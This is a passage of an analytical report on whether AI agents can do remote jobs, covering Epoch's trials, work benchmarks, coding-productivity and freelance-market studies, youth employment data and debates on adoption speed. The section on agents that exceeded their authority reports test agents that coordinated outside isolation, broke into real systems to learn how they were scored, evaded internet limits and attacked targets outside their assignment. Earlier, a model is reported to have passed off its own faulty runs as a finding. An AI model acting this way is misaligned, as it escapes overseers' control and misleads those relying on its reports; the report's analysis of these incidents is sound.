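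He began with a website that Epoch had built for an economic model with over 40 adjustable parameters. Given the research paper and the original site, Claude Code quickly produced a replica that ran, but many of its predictions differed widely from the real model's, and some features were missing.

Ho then gave Claude Opus 4.5 a set of survey results and asked for an article in Epoch's style. The first draft had no graphs and gave explanations that the data didn't support. He sent about forty comments over two rounds, as his colleagues do on his drafts. The revised article still had so many small errors that he would rather have started again.

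The last task was to move a finished article from Google Docs to Epoch's website and to Substack, a newsletter service. This dull work takes him about two hours. Claude struggled even to copy and paste the text. ChatGPT Atlas, OpenAI's browser agent, transferred the main text but made up the footnotes. At one point its cursor hovered over the button that would have sent the article to more than 10,000 subscribers.

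Ho gave each task a 5% or 10% chance of being automated by the end of 2026. He gave even odds that the website task would be automated by late 2027, the transfer by mid-2028, and the article by late 2028 or early 2029. These are one person's guesses about three tasks, made before a year of rapid improvement in computer use. He also did less to help the agents than an expert user might have.

Ho doesn't expect to lose his job when agents can do all three tasks. Epoch's staff used to write questions before podcast interviews. If Claude writes better ones, the hard part becomes understanding the answers and following up on them. Ho thinks the hard part of a job can shift like this many times before none is left, and that people often don't notice the remaining hard parts until the easier ones are automated. He expects his own job to last some years beyond 2029.

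### The Epoch Automation Reports

Epoch expanded Ho's trial into a regular test. According to Mantell and Stewart (2026) in *The Epoch Brief*, Epoch's researchers gave six models 11 tasks based on the organisation's work, from designing graphics to drafting short research articles. They graded the results against the standards they apply to employees, written out as rubrics, or lists of requirements.

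Hong, Burnham and Bye (2026) report in *We tried to automate Epoch* that the best models in October 2026, Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra, met 65% of the requirements on average. Epoch would hand over a task only if a model met 100% of its requirements. All six models in Hong's November round, including the newer Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra, also fell short of that standard.

The models did best at programming and data analysis and worst at tasks that required judgement or picking up a style from examples. For example, after seeing many of Epoch's charts, Fable 5.1 drew one with too much information, while Epoch's designer drew a simple one.

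GPT-6 Astra made a worse mistake when it ran a small trial experiment on other AI models. It set their token limit too low, so 22% of the runs ended without an answer. It then reported these failures as an important finding about the models' abilities, which would have misled anyone who read only its conclusions.

### Why 65% of a rubric is not 65% of a job

Hong and colleagues write that Epoch would have rejected or revised all of these pieces of work if an employee had submitted them. A manager can't use 65% of an experiment with a faulty design, and a fault at the start may mean running the whole experiment again.

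The requirements also differ in difficulty. Models could suggest promising research directions but had much more trouble turning them into experiments that someone could run. If agents meet the easy requirements first, the last third will take longer to meet than one would expect from the score.

The earlier arithmetic for 200 bookkeeping entries also shows how much these two measures can differ. Here a task has 20 requirements, and the agent has the same chance of meeting each one, regardless of whether it meets the others.

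| Chance of meeting each requirement | Chance of meeting all 20 |
|---|---|
| 65% | about 0.02% |
| 90% | 12% |
| 99% | 82% |

The requirements of a real task aren't independent. An agent that misunderstands the brief fails several at once, and one that understands it may pass them all. The gap between rubric scores and the share of tasks finished is therefore smaller than it would be if requirements were independent. Still, rubric scores can rise for a long time while agents finish almost no tasks, and the number of finished tasks can then rise very fast. So a steady rubric score is weak evidence that full automation of a task is far away.

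AA-Briefcase, a benchmark from Artificial Analysis, tests agents on projects that would run for weeks and involve thousands of emails, chat threads, meeting transcripts and data files. Claude Fable 5 met the largest share of the requirements, but The Decoder's *New benchmark exposes how badly AI struggles with real knowledge work* reports that it met all of them on only 3% of tasks. Weaker models missed relevant files or produced unusable results. Stronger ones met the obvious requirements but missed details that they could find only by combining several sources, and those omissions are harder for a busy manager to spot.

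The same caution applies to the Multimodal Knowledge Agent test, which Google DeepMind developed with Artificial Analysis. Experts from 83 occupations contributed to its 200 tasks, each of which would take a professional three to eight hours. In one, the agent checks whether the doors and windows match across the plans, sections and elevations of a five-storey building. Spider's Web's *Piszą wiersze, a nie radzą sobie z planem budynku* (2026) reports that Fable 5.2 came first with 56.6%. This score is a weighted share of the harder requirements it met, rather than the share of projects it finished. Gemini 4 Carbon scored 54.3% at less than a sixth of the cost per task, and the difference was too small to be conclusive.

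Epoch's own score is biased against the agents. The researchers removed a basic chart-making task because Fable 5.1 now produces an acceptable chart on the first try most of the time, and Epoch has partly automated that step. The 65% therefore covers only tasks that agents haven't yet mastered. If Epoch keeps removing tasks this way, the average could stay at 65% for years while agents take over more of the work.

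### Agents' Last Exam

Agents' Last Exam is a broader test of multistep professional assignments. Like OpenAI's GDPval, it covers fields chosen to represent the whole economy. The scores that developers quote include partial credit, so they don't show how many assignments an agent finished.

OpenAI says that GPT-6.2 Astra scored 5.5 points higher than Fable 5.2, at about 5% of the cost per task. IBTimes UK notes that Astra's score covers all 122 tasks and Fable's only 113, because the leaderboard excluded nine tasks that involved a fallback model. This probably doesn't change which model ranks higher, because Fable would have had to score about 75 points higher on those nine tasks than on the rest to close the gap. The cost comparison is less fair, since OpenAI ran Fable at its maximum effort setting and Astra at a lower one.

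Independent results are scarce. Tech Jack Solutions, a technology site, reports that RDI, a research centre at the University of California, Berkeley, evaluated the earlier Fable 5 and gave it 22%. That figure appeared in Anthropic's documentation, not in a separate publication by RDI. It may also use a different measure from OpenAI's figure, so the two can't be reliably compared to calculate how much agents have improved.

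Kan, Megalaa and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating Recent Model Releases on GDPx*, object to how Agents' Last Exam and GDPval choose their fields. They argue that AI will affect a few fields far more than others, and that many ordinary tasks are already not worth the price of a top model. Their own test leaves out industries such as government and real estate, and concentrates on areas such as chip design, biology and quantitative trading. GPT-6.2 Astra came first overall but did badly at software engineering.

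That is a reasonable way to decide which model a trading firm should buy. The broader selection is better for the remote-worker forecast, because the forecast covers most jobs that people do on a computer. An agent could excel at chip design and still fail at the work on quotes, claims and ledgers that far more people do.

On Harvey LAB-AA, a test of legal work, an agent scores zero on the main measure if its work contains a serious factual error, such as an invented citation. More tests could copy this rule. OpenAI says GPT-6.2 Astra passed more than twice as often as Fable 5.2, but IBTimes UK doesn't report either model's pass rate.

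### Months in the same post

Every test above ends when the agent hands in its work. RLI allows at most 24 hours per project. AA-Briefcase comes closer to the length of a real assignment, but the agent reads about the earlier weeks of the project in files instead of working through them. It doesn't have to deal with the consequences of a decision it made three weeks ago or change its plans when a client loses interest.

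The agent also doesn't have to get along with colleagues. In GDPval, RLI and APEX-Agents, it can't ask the client what a vague phrase means or show a rough version before finishing. Brand and Burnham add that the tasks are separate from a company's policies and strategy. They therefore expect agents that score highly to move people towards delegating and checking work, much as coding agents have done for programmers. They don't expect high scores to show that an agent can replace an employee.

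Taking responsibility means noticing problems that nobody has mentioned. Surge AI's *DAYJOB* (2026) tries to measure this with 50 simulated sets of tax records. One client, Anna, moved out of her flat in August 2024 and wants to know whether to sell it in October 2026 or January 2027. An agent correctly told her that she could qualify for a tax break on up to $250,000 of profit whichever date she chose. It didn't warn her that she would stop qualifying around the end of August 2027, which could matter if the sale fell through and she had to start again. Surge has an interest in showing such gaps because it sells data and testing services to AI developers, but a good accountant would have mentioned the deadline.

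One Useful Thing's *Fable 5.2 and Jagged AGI* describes a more open-ended trial. The author told Fable 5.2 to launch a business that would earn at least $20,000 in a year and take no more than 20 minutes of his time each month. The model considered 22 ideas and chose a newsletter for people who sell equipment to towns. It then read public agendas from 201 local governments to write the first issues. The author could judge the plan at once, but he would need a year to learn whether the business made $20,000. He also notes that using a computer is only one of many tasks in most jobs.

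A fair trial of a bookkeeping agent would take about a year. The agent would have to keep one firm's accounts while the firm changed a supplier, disputed a bill and reconsidered a decision about a van. At the end of the year, an accountant would check the books, including how the agent had recorded items such as a boiler.

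## What use in firms and labour markets shows

Employers have given agents to their staff without waiting for a fair test of them. The best records of the results come from programming, because software teams log almost every change they make. Programmers also adopted agents early, so their experience is the best available indication of what other remote workers might face.

### A company that set out to double its output

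In June 2025, the chief technology officer of a mid-sized software company told its engineers to double their productivity with AI within a year, measured by merged pull requests per engineer. A pull request is a set of code changes that a programmer submits for colleagues to check, and merging it puts the changes into the product.

He, Agarwal and colleagues (2026), in *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review*, followed 802 of the company's developers from January 2024 to April 2026. The company supplied the data but took no part in the analysis. The average active developer's monthly pull requests more than doubled, from 21.2 in early 2025 to 44.3 in April 2026.

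Some of this increase might have happened without AI, so the researchers used a method called difference-in-differences. Suppose a developer's output rises 50% after she starts using AI, while output rises 20% over the same months among colleagues whose AI use hasn't changed. The researchers would attribute only the increase beyond 20% to AI.

He and colleagues' main estimate with this method is that AI raised output by 46% at the level of use developers had reached by April 2026. Two other versions of the method, which compare adopters only with people who had not yet adopted, gave average increases of 14% and 18%, neither statistically significant at the 5% level. He and colleagues argue that these versions understate an effect that keeps growing with use. That is plausible, but the true size of the effect is uncertain because developers chose when to start using the tools and how heavily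 to use them.

The median pull request grew from 35 lines to 61, and the additional pull requests included more new features and bug fixes, so developers don't seem to have hit the target by splitting their work into smaller pieces. However, nobody measured what the added code was worth. Adopting AI raised output by 44% in projects the company had started since 2022, but by only 12% in older ones, and the smaller figure could be due to chance. Older code may depend more on knowledge that nobody wrote down, but the newer projects also used more modern technology, which may also explain the difference.

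The extra code put a strain on reviewers. The number of pull requests per reviewer doubled, and the share that any person reviewed fell from 89% to 68%, while automated review rose from about 19% to 84%. Human reviewers also commented on a smaller share of pull requests, down from about 39% to 21%. In open-source projects, too, *On Autopilot* (2026) found that most pull requests made by a person with AI closed without an explicit review.

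The company did not reverse more of its changes afterwards, which is evidence against a sudden drop in quality but weaker evidence against slow damage, such as code becoming harder to maintain. Similarly, a bookkeeping practice that stopped reading its agents' entries might not notice a problem until it prepared the annual accounts.

Nothing in He and colleagues' figures suggests that the company replaced its programmers. Total pull requests rose 3.1-fold while the number per developer rose 2.09-fold, so about 50% more people were submitting code. Some of the new submitters may have been managers, whose output rose most in proportion. By the end, about 90% of pull requests carried the company's label for AI-written work. The developers still had their jobs, but they spent more of their work directing agents and approving the agents' code.

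The company was also an unusually favourable place to try the agents because it put no limit on AI spending. The bill for Claude Code alone reached $856 per developer per month, or about $19 per pull request. That is cheap compared with a programmer's salary, but it excludes the time people spent directing the agents and reviewing the results.

### From code to finished software

Employers want working software, and more pull requests are only a step towards it. *Writing Code vs. Shipping Code* (Demirer, Musolff and Yang, 2026) studied more than 100,000 developers on GitHub, a site where programmers store and share code. The study combined records of each developer's work with records of their AI use, then compared developers who adopted AI with similar developers who had not.

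AI that completes a line of code as the programmer types raised the number of commits, or saved changes, by 40%. The cumulative gain reached 140% with interactive agents and 180% with agents that work on their own. Gains were smaller at each later stage of production. The table combines figures from MIT Sloan, where Demirer works, and the trade publication LeadDev.

| Stage of the work | Increase with AI |
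|---|---|
| Lines of code | 741% |
| Commits | 180% |
| Pull requests | 65% |
| Projects | 50% |
| Releases | 30% (MIT Sloan) or 20% (LeadDev) |

Even the number of releases may overstate the benefit. Demirer and colleagues found moderately more new apps across four app marketplaces, but no increase in total app use.

Their explanation is that human work is the bottleneck, because somebody still has to decide what to build, review it and fit it into the rest of the product. They estimate that the elasticity of substitution between AI and human effort, which measures how easily one can replace the other, is 0.25. An elasticity of zero would mean the two work only in fixed proportions, like left and right shoes, and a very high one would mean they are interchangeable.

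A standard formula shows how restrictive that is. If AI effort *A* and human effort *H* matter equally and both start at 1, an elasticity of 0.25 gives

output = (½*A*⁻³ + ½*H*⁻³)^(−1/3)

Doubling *A* while *H* stays at 1 raises output by 21%. Raising *A* by 180% raises output by 24%, and no increase in *A* can raise it by more than 26%. The equal weights are an assumption for illustration, but the result shows how a large rise in coding can produce a small rise in releases.

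This fits AI assisting programmers much better than AI replacing them. A full AI remote worker would also do the human part, and the formula would then no longer apply. The estimate therefore describes the tools people were using when Demirer and colleagues collected their data, and a better agent could raise the elasticity itself. Forecasters can watch whether releases begin to rise about as fast as commits, as they should if agents start to replace programmers.

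Anthropic found in its own data that sessions with its coding agent went better when the user understood the problem, whether or not they had trained as a programmer. It concludes that coding agents are not substituting for domain expertise. Anthropic sells the agent, so it has reason to reassure potential buyers, although it could equally gain from claiming that its agents replace staff.

### What companies report

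Programming is only part of office work. McKinsey's survey of companies, *The state of AI in 2026*, covers the rest in less detail. Among firms with revenue above $1 billion, 40% said they were scaling agents, up from 27% a year earlier. The share reporting any effect of AI on operating profit stayed at 37%.

The survey shows that agents are moving beyond pilots in large companies. It provides much less evidence about whether they do anyone's job, because a firm can count itself as scaling agents if its agents draft emails for a thousand employees who all keep their jobs. The answers come from the companies, and McKinsey sells advice on adopting AI. But McKinsey's interest in selling AI projects would tend to inflate the profit figure, so the figure's failure to rise is more believable.

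The Stanford economist Nick Bloom similarly reports that most firms in a survey of nearly 6,000 executives had seen little measurable impact so far. He said this in the press release for a study by the freelance marketplace Upwork (2026), whose economic advisory council he sits on.

Surveys like these would miss some substitution because it happens without anyone deciding to replace a worker. OpenAI's *How AI is expanding what people do at work* (2026) analysed over 800,000 messages from US ChatGPT users and found that 43.5% of those about occupation-specific tasks concerned tasks from an occupation other than the user's own. OpenAI's examples include a small-business owner doing basic financial analysis. If a client of our bookkeeper starts doing this, the bookkeeper may lose two hours of work a month, which no employment survey will record as a job lost to AI. The client is using AI as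 a tool and still does part of the work.

OpenAI's *How workers are unlocking new ways of working* (2026) adds that people come to use AI regularly for some of these borrowed tasks. Jobs could broaden in this way while their titles stay the same. Firms may later need fewer specialists as a result, but chatbot messages can't show whether they do.

### Freelance markets

Replacement by AI should show up sooner among freelancers than among employees, because a client who no longer needs a translator can stop posting jobs without having to dismiss anyone.

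Siddiq and Zhang (2026), in *Human Capital, AI, and Labor Commoditization*, tracked 49,610 freelancers on Upwork from January 2021 to March 2026. They scored each freelancer's exposure as the share of tasks in their line of work that someone with access to a language model could do in half the time or less without loss of quality. Legal translation scores 0.80, accounting 0.20 and photography 0.02. They then compared more and less exposed lines of work by how the number of contracts changed after ChatGPT's release in November 2022.

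Contracts in the most exposed work, such as translation, fell about 7.0% relative to work with no exposure, and the gap was 9.6% in the last four quarters of the data. The estimate assumes that the effect grows in proportion to exposure, so accounting, with about a quarter of translation's exposure score, would have lost about 1.8% overall and 2.5% in the last four quarters. These losses are small for a period that began with GPT-3.5 and ended with Claude Opus 4.6.

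The estimated losses may be too small because the sample contains only people who had work in 2022 and still had a visible profile in March 2026, which leaves out anyone who closed their account. The exposure scores are also based on a language model without the tools that recent agents have. On the other hand, the losses could be overstated if clients in exposed fields moved to freelancers who joined after 2022. That shift would appear in the study as a fall in demand, although people were still doing the work.

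Siddiq and Zhang mainly wanted to know what clients look for. They trained a model to predict each freelancer's contracts from the freelancer's self-description, qualifications and experience, reputation on the site, and hourly rate. To find how much each of these four factors mattered, they added it to every possible combination of the others and averaged the change in the prediction.

After ChatGPT's release, the three signals of skill together lost 7.8% of their importance in the most exposed work, relative to unexposed work, while price became 1.1% more important. Much of the fall in the skill signals occurred because the contributions of these signals and price must add up to predicted demand, which was also falling. Falling demand doesn't explain why price became more important. Work also moved towards cheaper freelancers.

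A likely reason is that clients expect AI to narrow the difference between a good freelancer and an average one. Even if an agent doesn't replace the bookkeeper, clients might see less reason to pay extra for twenty years' experience. Siddiq and Zhang can't observe the quality of the finished work, so they can't tell whether such clients would be right.

#### Other counts of freelance work

*Who Is AI Replacing* and a study summarized in *How Is Generative AI Impacting the Freelance Job Market*, from Vienna's Complexity Science Hub, both examined the period around ChatGPT's release and found larger effects on particular kinds of job. More recently, *AI冲击自由职业小额合同* (2026), from the Chinese news site Huxiu, reports the data firm Vollna's count of over 2.2 million Upwork projects. Rzeczpospolita's *AI przejmuje proste zlecenia* covers the Polish platform Useme, which settled almost 125,000 contracts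 in the year to September 2026.

| Source | Period | Change |
|---|---|---|
| *Who Is AI Replacing* | Eight months after ChatGPT's release | Postings for automation-prone writing and coding jobs down 21%, relative to manual-intensive ones |
| CSH | About a year before and after the release | "About Us" web pages down 50%, translation of Western languages down 30% |
| Huxiu, from Vollna | 2025 | Writing down 32%, IT and networking down 27%, translation down 20% |
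| Rzeczpospolita, from Useme | Year to September 2026 | Translation down 14%, copywriting down 12%, video production up by over two-thirds |

The last two rows have no comparison group, so they can't separate the effect of AI from that of a general slump. This matters for Upwork, where postings fell in 11 of the 12 main categories in 2025. In the first half of 2026, postings fell 19.1% overall, and entry-level postings fell 29.3%. The entry-level share of postings therefore shrank by about an eighth, and a general slump is a less obvious explanation for this change.

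The changes across kinds of work roughly match the results of ability tests. Writing and translation work fell, and language models are good at both. Video production work grew, and agents still do poorly on many multimedia projects in the Remote Labor Index. According to Useme, AI also sped up video editing and made new kinds of advertising video possible. When a tool does part of a job, the job gets cheaper and clients may order more of it. If an agent could deliver the finished video, the extra orders might not go to people.

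Some freelancers now earn their living by fixing AI's mistakes. La Nación's *Nueva paradoja de la IA*, drawing on a report in The Guardian, describes a graphic designer in Spain who got 60% to 70% of her 2025 income from repairing AI-generated images. The pay was low, and sometimes she had to start from scratch. Freelancer.com listed 10,760 such jobs worldwide, up 87% between August 2025 and June 2026. These jobs are too few to make up for the losses in writing and translation, but they are direct evidence that some clients try AI, fail to get usable work and go back to a person.

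#### The platforms' own account

OpenAI and Upwork published a joint study on 10 November 2026. OpenAI's *Work at the Frontier* describes shifting demand, new combinations of skills, and larger budgets and more hours for AI-related projects. Both companies benefit if readers conclude that AI creates freelance work. Upwork's assistant, Uma, runs on OpenAI's models. *You Can Now Use Upwork in ChatGPT to Find Freelancers* (Yeung, 2026) reports that Upwork has an app inside ChatGPT and that the two companies had announced a joint training scheme.

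The finding may well be correct, but larger budgets for AI-related projects would not show whether AI has reduced the amount of work for freelancers. Building an AI system into a shop's website is a bigger project than designing a logo, and would have been before ChatGPT.

Averages can also rise because small jobs disappear. Suppose a platform has ten jobs at $100 and ten at $1,000, so the average is $550. If AI takes eight of the small jobs, the average rises to $850, although no client pays more than before and freelancers have lost $800. This may have happened at Useme, where the median copywriting order rose by more than 22% while the number of orders fell. It may also have happened at Upwork, which said on its investor call for the third quarter of 2026 that its platform "continued its rotation toward higher-value, more complex work" (Upwork, 2026). Earlier in the year, according to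 Huxiu, Upwork had acknowledged that AI was hurting contracts of $500 or less.

In Upwork's July study, contracts for generative AI and creative production grew 90% in a year, while earnings per contract fell 13%. Together, these figures imply that total earnings in the category rose by about 65%. Siddiq and Zhang's account would lead one to expect this combination of more paid work and lower pay per contract.

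### Young workers in exposed jobs

Most remote workers have an employer, so payroll records are the best place to look for them. Stanford economists Erik Brynjolfsson, Bharat Chandar and Ruyu Chen have used these records to track US employment in a study known as "Canaries". In its August 2026 update, employment among 22- to 25-year-olds in the jobs most exposed to AI was 19% below that of their peers. The update also reports "No Widespread Displacement" in its title.

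*Payrolls to Prompts* (2026), a study of firms that substitute AI for labour, reports that earlier research found a sharp relative decline in employment for young workers in occupations exposed to AI, broadly stable employment for experienced workers, and little change in wages.

Agents could produce this pattern without being able to hold a job. A junior bookkeeper spends much of the day on tasks that somebody else has chosen and will check, such as matching payments to invoices, and agents do these tasks best. The senior bookkeeper decides what the owner meant by "boiler repair" and is responsible for the accounts. An agent that saves her five hours a week may remove the reason to hire a junior, although it couldn't replace either of them. The drop in entry-level work on Upwork is consistent with this explanation.

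Remote work, rather than AI, could explain reduced graduate hiring in jobs exposed to AI. Many of these jobs can also be done from home, and beginners are harder to train at a distance because they learn by watching colleagues and asking small questions. A company that went remote during the pandemic might have stopped hiring graduates even without ChatGPT. It might also have realized that a job done from home could be done more cheaply from another country.

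The first version of the Stanford economists' study, in 2025, found that jobs suited to remote work did not account for the whole pattern. This weakens the objection but does not rule it out. The two causes can also work together, because a firm that has written down its procedures for remote staff has done much of the preparation an AI agent needs.

#### How much the data can attribute to AI

A gap of 19% can arise even if no young people lose their jobs. Suppose 100 young people would normally take exposed jobs and 100 would take other jobs. If AI leads ten people to switch from the first group to the second, 90 take exposed jobs and 110 take other jobs. Employment in exposed jobs is then 18% lower than in the other jobs, though nobody is out of work. Those ten may earn less than they had hoped, but we can't tell from the gap alone.

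The comparison also assumes that exposed and unexposed jobs would have followed the same path without AI. A shock that hits exposed jobs harder than unexposed ones can therefore be mistaken for an effect of AI, and several came at about the time of ChatGPT's release in 2022. Interest rates rose sharply that year, and technology companies were cutting back after hiring heavily during the pandemic. Researchers can check whether the two groups moved together before ChatGPT, and Siddiq and Zhang found that they mostly did on Upwork. But this check cannot rule out a separate shock that began at about the same time as ChatGPT.

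Exposure scores are another weakness of the employment studies, because they rate what AI might do in an occupation, not what firms use it for. He and colleagues had logs of each developer's AI use, which gives them a stronger basis for saying that AI changed output. But their study covers one company, while the employment studies cover a whole country with a much rougher measure. No study has yet combined individual usage logs with national coverage.

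Even if AI caused all of the gap, the data wouldn't show how. One firm may have stopped hiring juniors because its agents do their work, and another because its managers read that agents soon will. Only the first is evidence about what agents can do. A better study would randomly choose which of several hundred firms get a capable agent first, then track hiring at all of them for a few years. Without such a study, the employment figures support only the conclusion that AI has probably reduced openings for beginners in some exposed jobs. There is no sign yet of agents taking over whole occupations.

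### Agents that exceeded their authority

Employers have to give an agent the same access as an employee if they want it to do more than assist. Several incidents in 2026 provide evidence about whether that is safe.

In July, agents that OpenAI was testing for hacking ability broke into the real systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. METR investigated and found that about 1,200 agents that were supposed to be isolated had exchanged over 70,000 messages and files. About 700 of them joined the attack, mainly, it seems, to learn how the test was scored. At the end of the month, Anthropic disclosed that its models had breached three real organizations during tests set up wrongly, Anadolu Agency reported.

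The companies responded by stopping some of their work. In August, OpenAI announced a two-week pause in some training of its latest models, and Anthropic reported that it had paused its riskier training for several weeks. On 20 September, an agent in an OpenAI training run got around the limits on its internet access. OpenAI stopped that run and said it would pause all other training, testing and tool use involving its most capable models until it was confident in additional safeguards. The Associated Press linked the pause to different incidents, in which OpenAI's agents had probed US government sites over the summer.

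OpenAI then shelved GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had planned to release in October. According to Reuters, citing The Wall Street Journal, the model did not reliably stay within its authorized scope in internal tests. By November OpenAI had launched the model's successor, GPT-6.2 Astra, in ChatGPT's product for office work. The launch shows that OpenAI considered the newer model safe enough to sell, but it isn't independent evidence that the fault has been fixed.

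Independent evidence can be quite different from a developer's own. In OpenAI's tests on computer tasks, GPT-6 Astra had misbehaved far less often than the older GPT-5.6 Sol. The UK's AI Security Institute tested both models in a simulated network with OpenAI's protective filters switched off, according to TNW. Astra completed an unrequested attack on targets outside its assignment in 29.2% of runs, compared with 6.3% for Sol.

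Both results can be right. The tests covered different situations, and a more capable model can complete an attack that a weaker one would start but fail to finish. A lower rate of misbehaviour therefore doesn't guarantee less damage to an employer, because the remaining cases may be more serious.

These figures do not measure how likely a bookkeeping agent is to misuse a firm's bank login. Most of the incidents occurred in hacking tests or in training, and the developers had sometimes removed the usual protections. An agent closing the month's books has far less reason to access another company's systems. But it does run into limits on its access, such as a locked accounting period or a missing password, and agents in these incidents treated such limits as obstacles.

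Employers usually give a new bookkeeper more access than she needs, because it saves time and she has a reputation and a job to lose. An AI agent has neither, so its access should be narrow enough that the firm could survive the worst the agent could do with it. The agent should have its own login, so that the records show which entries it made, and access only to the systems that the month's work requires. The firm also needs a way to cut off the agent that doesn't depend on the agent's own machine.

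The Hugging Face incident is another reason not to let one agent approve payments that another has prepared. Besides making the same mistakes, the two might coordinate. OpenAI, which has far more expertise than a small firm, failed to keep about 1,200 agents from coordinating.

An agent with narrow access has to stop and wait for a person each time it needs something outside its limits, and that person's time adds to the cost of the work. If our bookkeeper's firm has to approve thirty requests a month, the agent is a useful assistant, but the firm still needs someone to do part of the job.

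## Why capable agents might spread slowly or quickly

A firm whose agent stops thirty times a month for approval could rearrange the work, for example by having the agent prepare all the month's payments for the owner to approve in one sitting. Changes like this take time, and people who agree about what agents can do may still disagree by decades about how long firms will need to adapt.

### The case for slow spread

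In *AI as Normal Technology*, the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor make the best-known argument that adapting to AI will be slow. They treat AI as a general-purpose technology like electricity or the internet. Narayanan expects AI to change the world as much as the industrial revolution did, but he thinks the largest changes will take decades.

In *What will be left for us to work on?*, a lecture to machine-learning researchers, Narayanan (2026) divides the process into four stages. The last column of this table applies them to bookkeeping.

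| Stage | Narayanan's example from programming | Equivalent in bookkeeping |
|---|---|---|
| Methods | Language models improve | The same models get better at reading invoices |
| Products | Companies build coding agents | A company builds an agent that works in a small firm's accounts program |
| Early adoption | Programmers try the agents casually, then develop more careful methods | Some practices let the agent match payments |
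| Adaptation | Teams may write their own software instead of buying it | Suppliers, banks and firms may exchange records continuously, with no month-end close |

Developers release new models every few months, and a programmer can try a new product in an afternoon. Firms adapt much more slowly because they have to redesign jobs and change training and contracts. Narayanan says this adaptation takes decades and has not really started even in programming, where people adopted agents early. His argument is about whether firms will use agents in place of people, so he could be right even if agents can do most remote jobs by 2030.

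In a paper for the Economic Innovation Group, Steven Davis expects uncertainty about liability to slow the rollout of commercial AI. If a faulty AI diagnosis harmed a patient, for example, it may be unclear whether the doctor, the developer, the supplier of the training data or the insurer that required the tool would be liable. The bookkeeper's firm would face a smaller version of this problem if an agent's mistake led to a tax penalty.

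Safety concerns slow adoption most where mistakes do lasting harm. Narayanan and Kapoor argue that in safety-critical fields, adoption lags decades behind what the technology can do. A hospital can't let an agent harm patients to find out how often it fails, but a firm can usually correct an agent's mistakes in a ledger. The lag should therefore be shorter for bookkeeping than for medicine, and many remote jobs are more like bookkeeping in this respect.

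Unwritten knowledge further delays the spread of agents because each firm has to write down its own. The employees who know, for example, that half of a phone bill is for private use may be the ones whose jobs the agent threatens, so they would have little reason to help.

Firms also have to decide how to divide the work. *The Economic Impacts of Generative AI on the Structure of Work* (Demirer, Horton and colleagues, 2025) models production as a series of steps that a firm groups into tasks and then into jobs. Narrower jobs let workers specialize, but they also create more hand-offs. Suppose an agent can match payments and prepare the balance sheet, but the bookkeeper still has to ask the owner about payments that don't match. The work then passes from agent to bookkeeper and back, and somebody has to explain the context each time. The firm may save little until it regroups the steps.

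### What happened with electricity

Narayanan's main historical example is the factory. A steam-powered factory had one massive engine, with gears and belts that carried its power around the building. When electricity arrived, factory owners tried replacing the steam engine with an electric power source and leaving everything else alone. They expected this to be much more efficient, but it didn't work.

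The large gains came when factories brought electric power to wherever the work needed it, which let them lay out the building around an assembly line instead of around the engine. This took 40 years, partly because firms also had to change how they trained, hired and dismissed workers. Narayanan compares the failed first attempt to the idea of AI agents as drop-in replacements for people.

A firm that gives an agent the bookkeeper's inbox and changes nothing else is making the same kind of swap. It closes its books monthly because that suits a person with other work to do. An agent could match each payment to an invoice within minutes, but this would help the owner little if suppliers still sent invoices at the end of the month.

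The comparison is less useful for predicting when people will lose work. A factory owner who replaced the engine still had to pay the workers, but a firm that replaces a bookkeeper with an agent saves a salary, so it might do that at once and reorganize later for the larger gains. Changing a bookkeeping procedure is also cheaper than rebuilding a factory, and agents could do some of the redesign. Narayanan limits his argument to a world without a sharp break such as recursive self-improvement.

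### A worker who needs no reorganization

Aschenbrenner's prediction of sudden adoption counters this argument, although he wrote it two years before Narayanan's lecture. Firms already know how to take on a remote employee, so they would not have to rebuild anything if an agent could join in the same way.

His reply also explains why adoption might stay low until shortly before it jumps. Suppose a firm must spend $20,000 on new procedures and file preparation to use today's agent, which then saves it $10,000 a year. Over three years the firm gains $10,000. If it waits a year for an agent that costs only $2,000 to onboard, it gets only two years of savings but gains $18,000. If thousands of firms make the same calculation and wait, many of them will adopt at about the same time.

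The history of working from home shows that adoption can jump suddenly. According to Davis, Americans worked 0.6% of paid days from home in 1975, 3.4% in 2005 and 7.2% in 2019. Then the pandemic made the practice widespread almost at once. However, firms had no choice, and they kept the same employees in the same jobs. A good bookkeeping agent would put less pressure on firms than the pandemic did, at least until competitors used it to cut their prices.

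#### What the reply takes for granted

Aschenbrenner names three obstacles: onboarding, time to think and computer use. He largely assumes that an agent will meet the other requirements of a remote job.

- **Learning after the first month.** If an agent learns little from corrections, the owner has to keep writing instructions, which is the tedious work that a drop-in worker was supposed to remove.
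- **Resisting fraud.** The agent has to read strangers' invoices without obeying instructions hidden in them.
- **Keeping within its authority.** An agent has no job or reputation to lose, so the firm has to set up limits that it could often do without for an employee.
- **Needing little supervision.** If somebody must check everything the agent does, the firm has to create a checking job that it didn't have before.

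An agent without these abilities can still be useful, but the firm has to reorganize to use it, so Narayanan's argument applies. The incidents of 2026 suggest that authority, at least, is still a serious problem.

But firms may not have to solve these problems alone. An accounting software vendor could sell its program with a separate login for agents, payment limits, a full record of changes and a guarantee against losses. The vendor would then do much of the reorganizing once for all its customers. Factories switching to electric power had no equivalent, because each had to change its own layout. Adoption could be fast in trades where most firms use the same few programs, as many small firms do for their accounts.

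Early experience with agents as colleagues is mixed. One Useful Thing's *The Organizational AI Gap* describes Claude Tag, which Anthropic launched in June 2026 to put its model into a team's chat channels. The author's team found the model very capable but didn't know what its role was. The model took orders from everyone and produced a lot of material, with confusing results.

Executives told One Useful Thing that a few teams of two or three people had become 10 to 100 times more productive, but that this had caused disputes with other departments instead of a company-wide boom. Nobody measured these gains, but the executives' impressions suggest that even very capable agents don't fit into a company as easily as Aschenbrenner expected.

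### The coordination threshold

Imas, Koh and Legg, three researchers at Google DeepMind, think a sudden change would depend on how well agents work together. *The Economics of Intelligence* (2026) calls this coordination and separates it from competence, an AI's skill at individual tasks. In an online summary, Imas argues that a single agent is the wrong thing to study because organizations, rather than individuals, compete in markets.

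The essay draws on a question from the economist Ronald Coase: if organizing work inside a firm saves money, why isn't there one giant firm? Infobae's *Todos seremos jefes de agentes de IA* (2026) summarizes the answer: people have limited attention, each hand-off loses information, and employees look after their own careers. These problems grow with the firm and eventually outweigh the savings.

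People gain from working together partly because their strengths differ. In a study reported by Infobae, researchers tested 100 people in six subjects and found that skill in one predicted little about skill in another. Pairs with complementary strengths did 32% better than random pairs. Copies of one AI model have the same strengths and weaknesses, so another copy often adds capacity but no new skill.

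Combining the two abilities gives four cases.

| | Limited coordination | Very good coordination |
|---|---|---|
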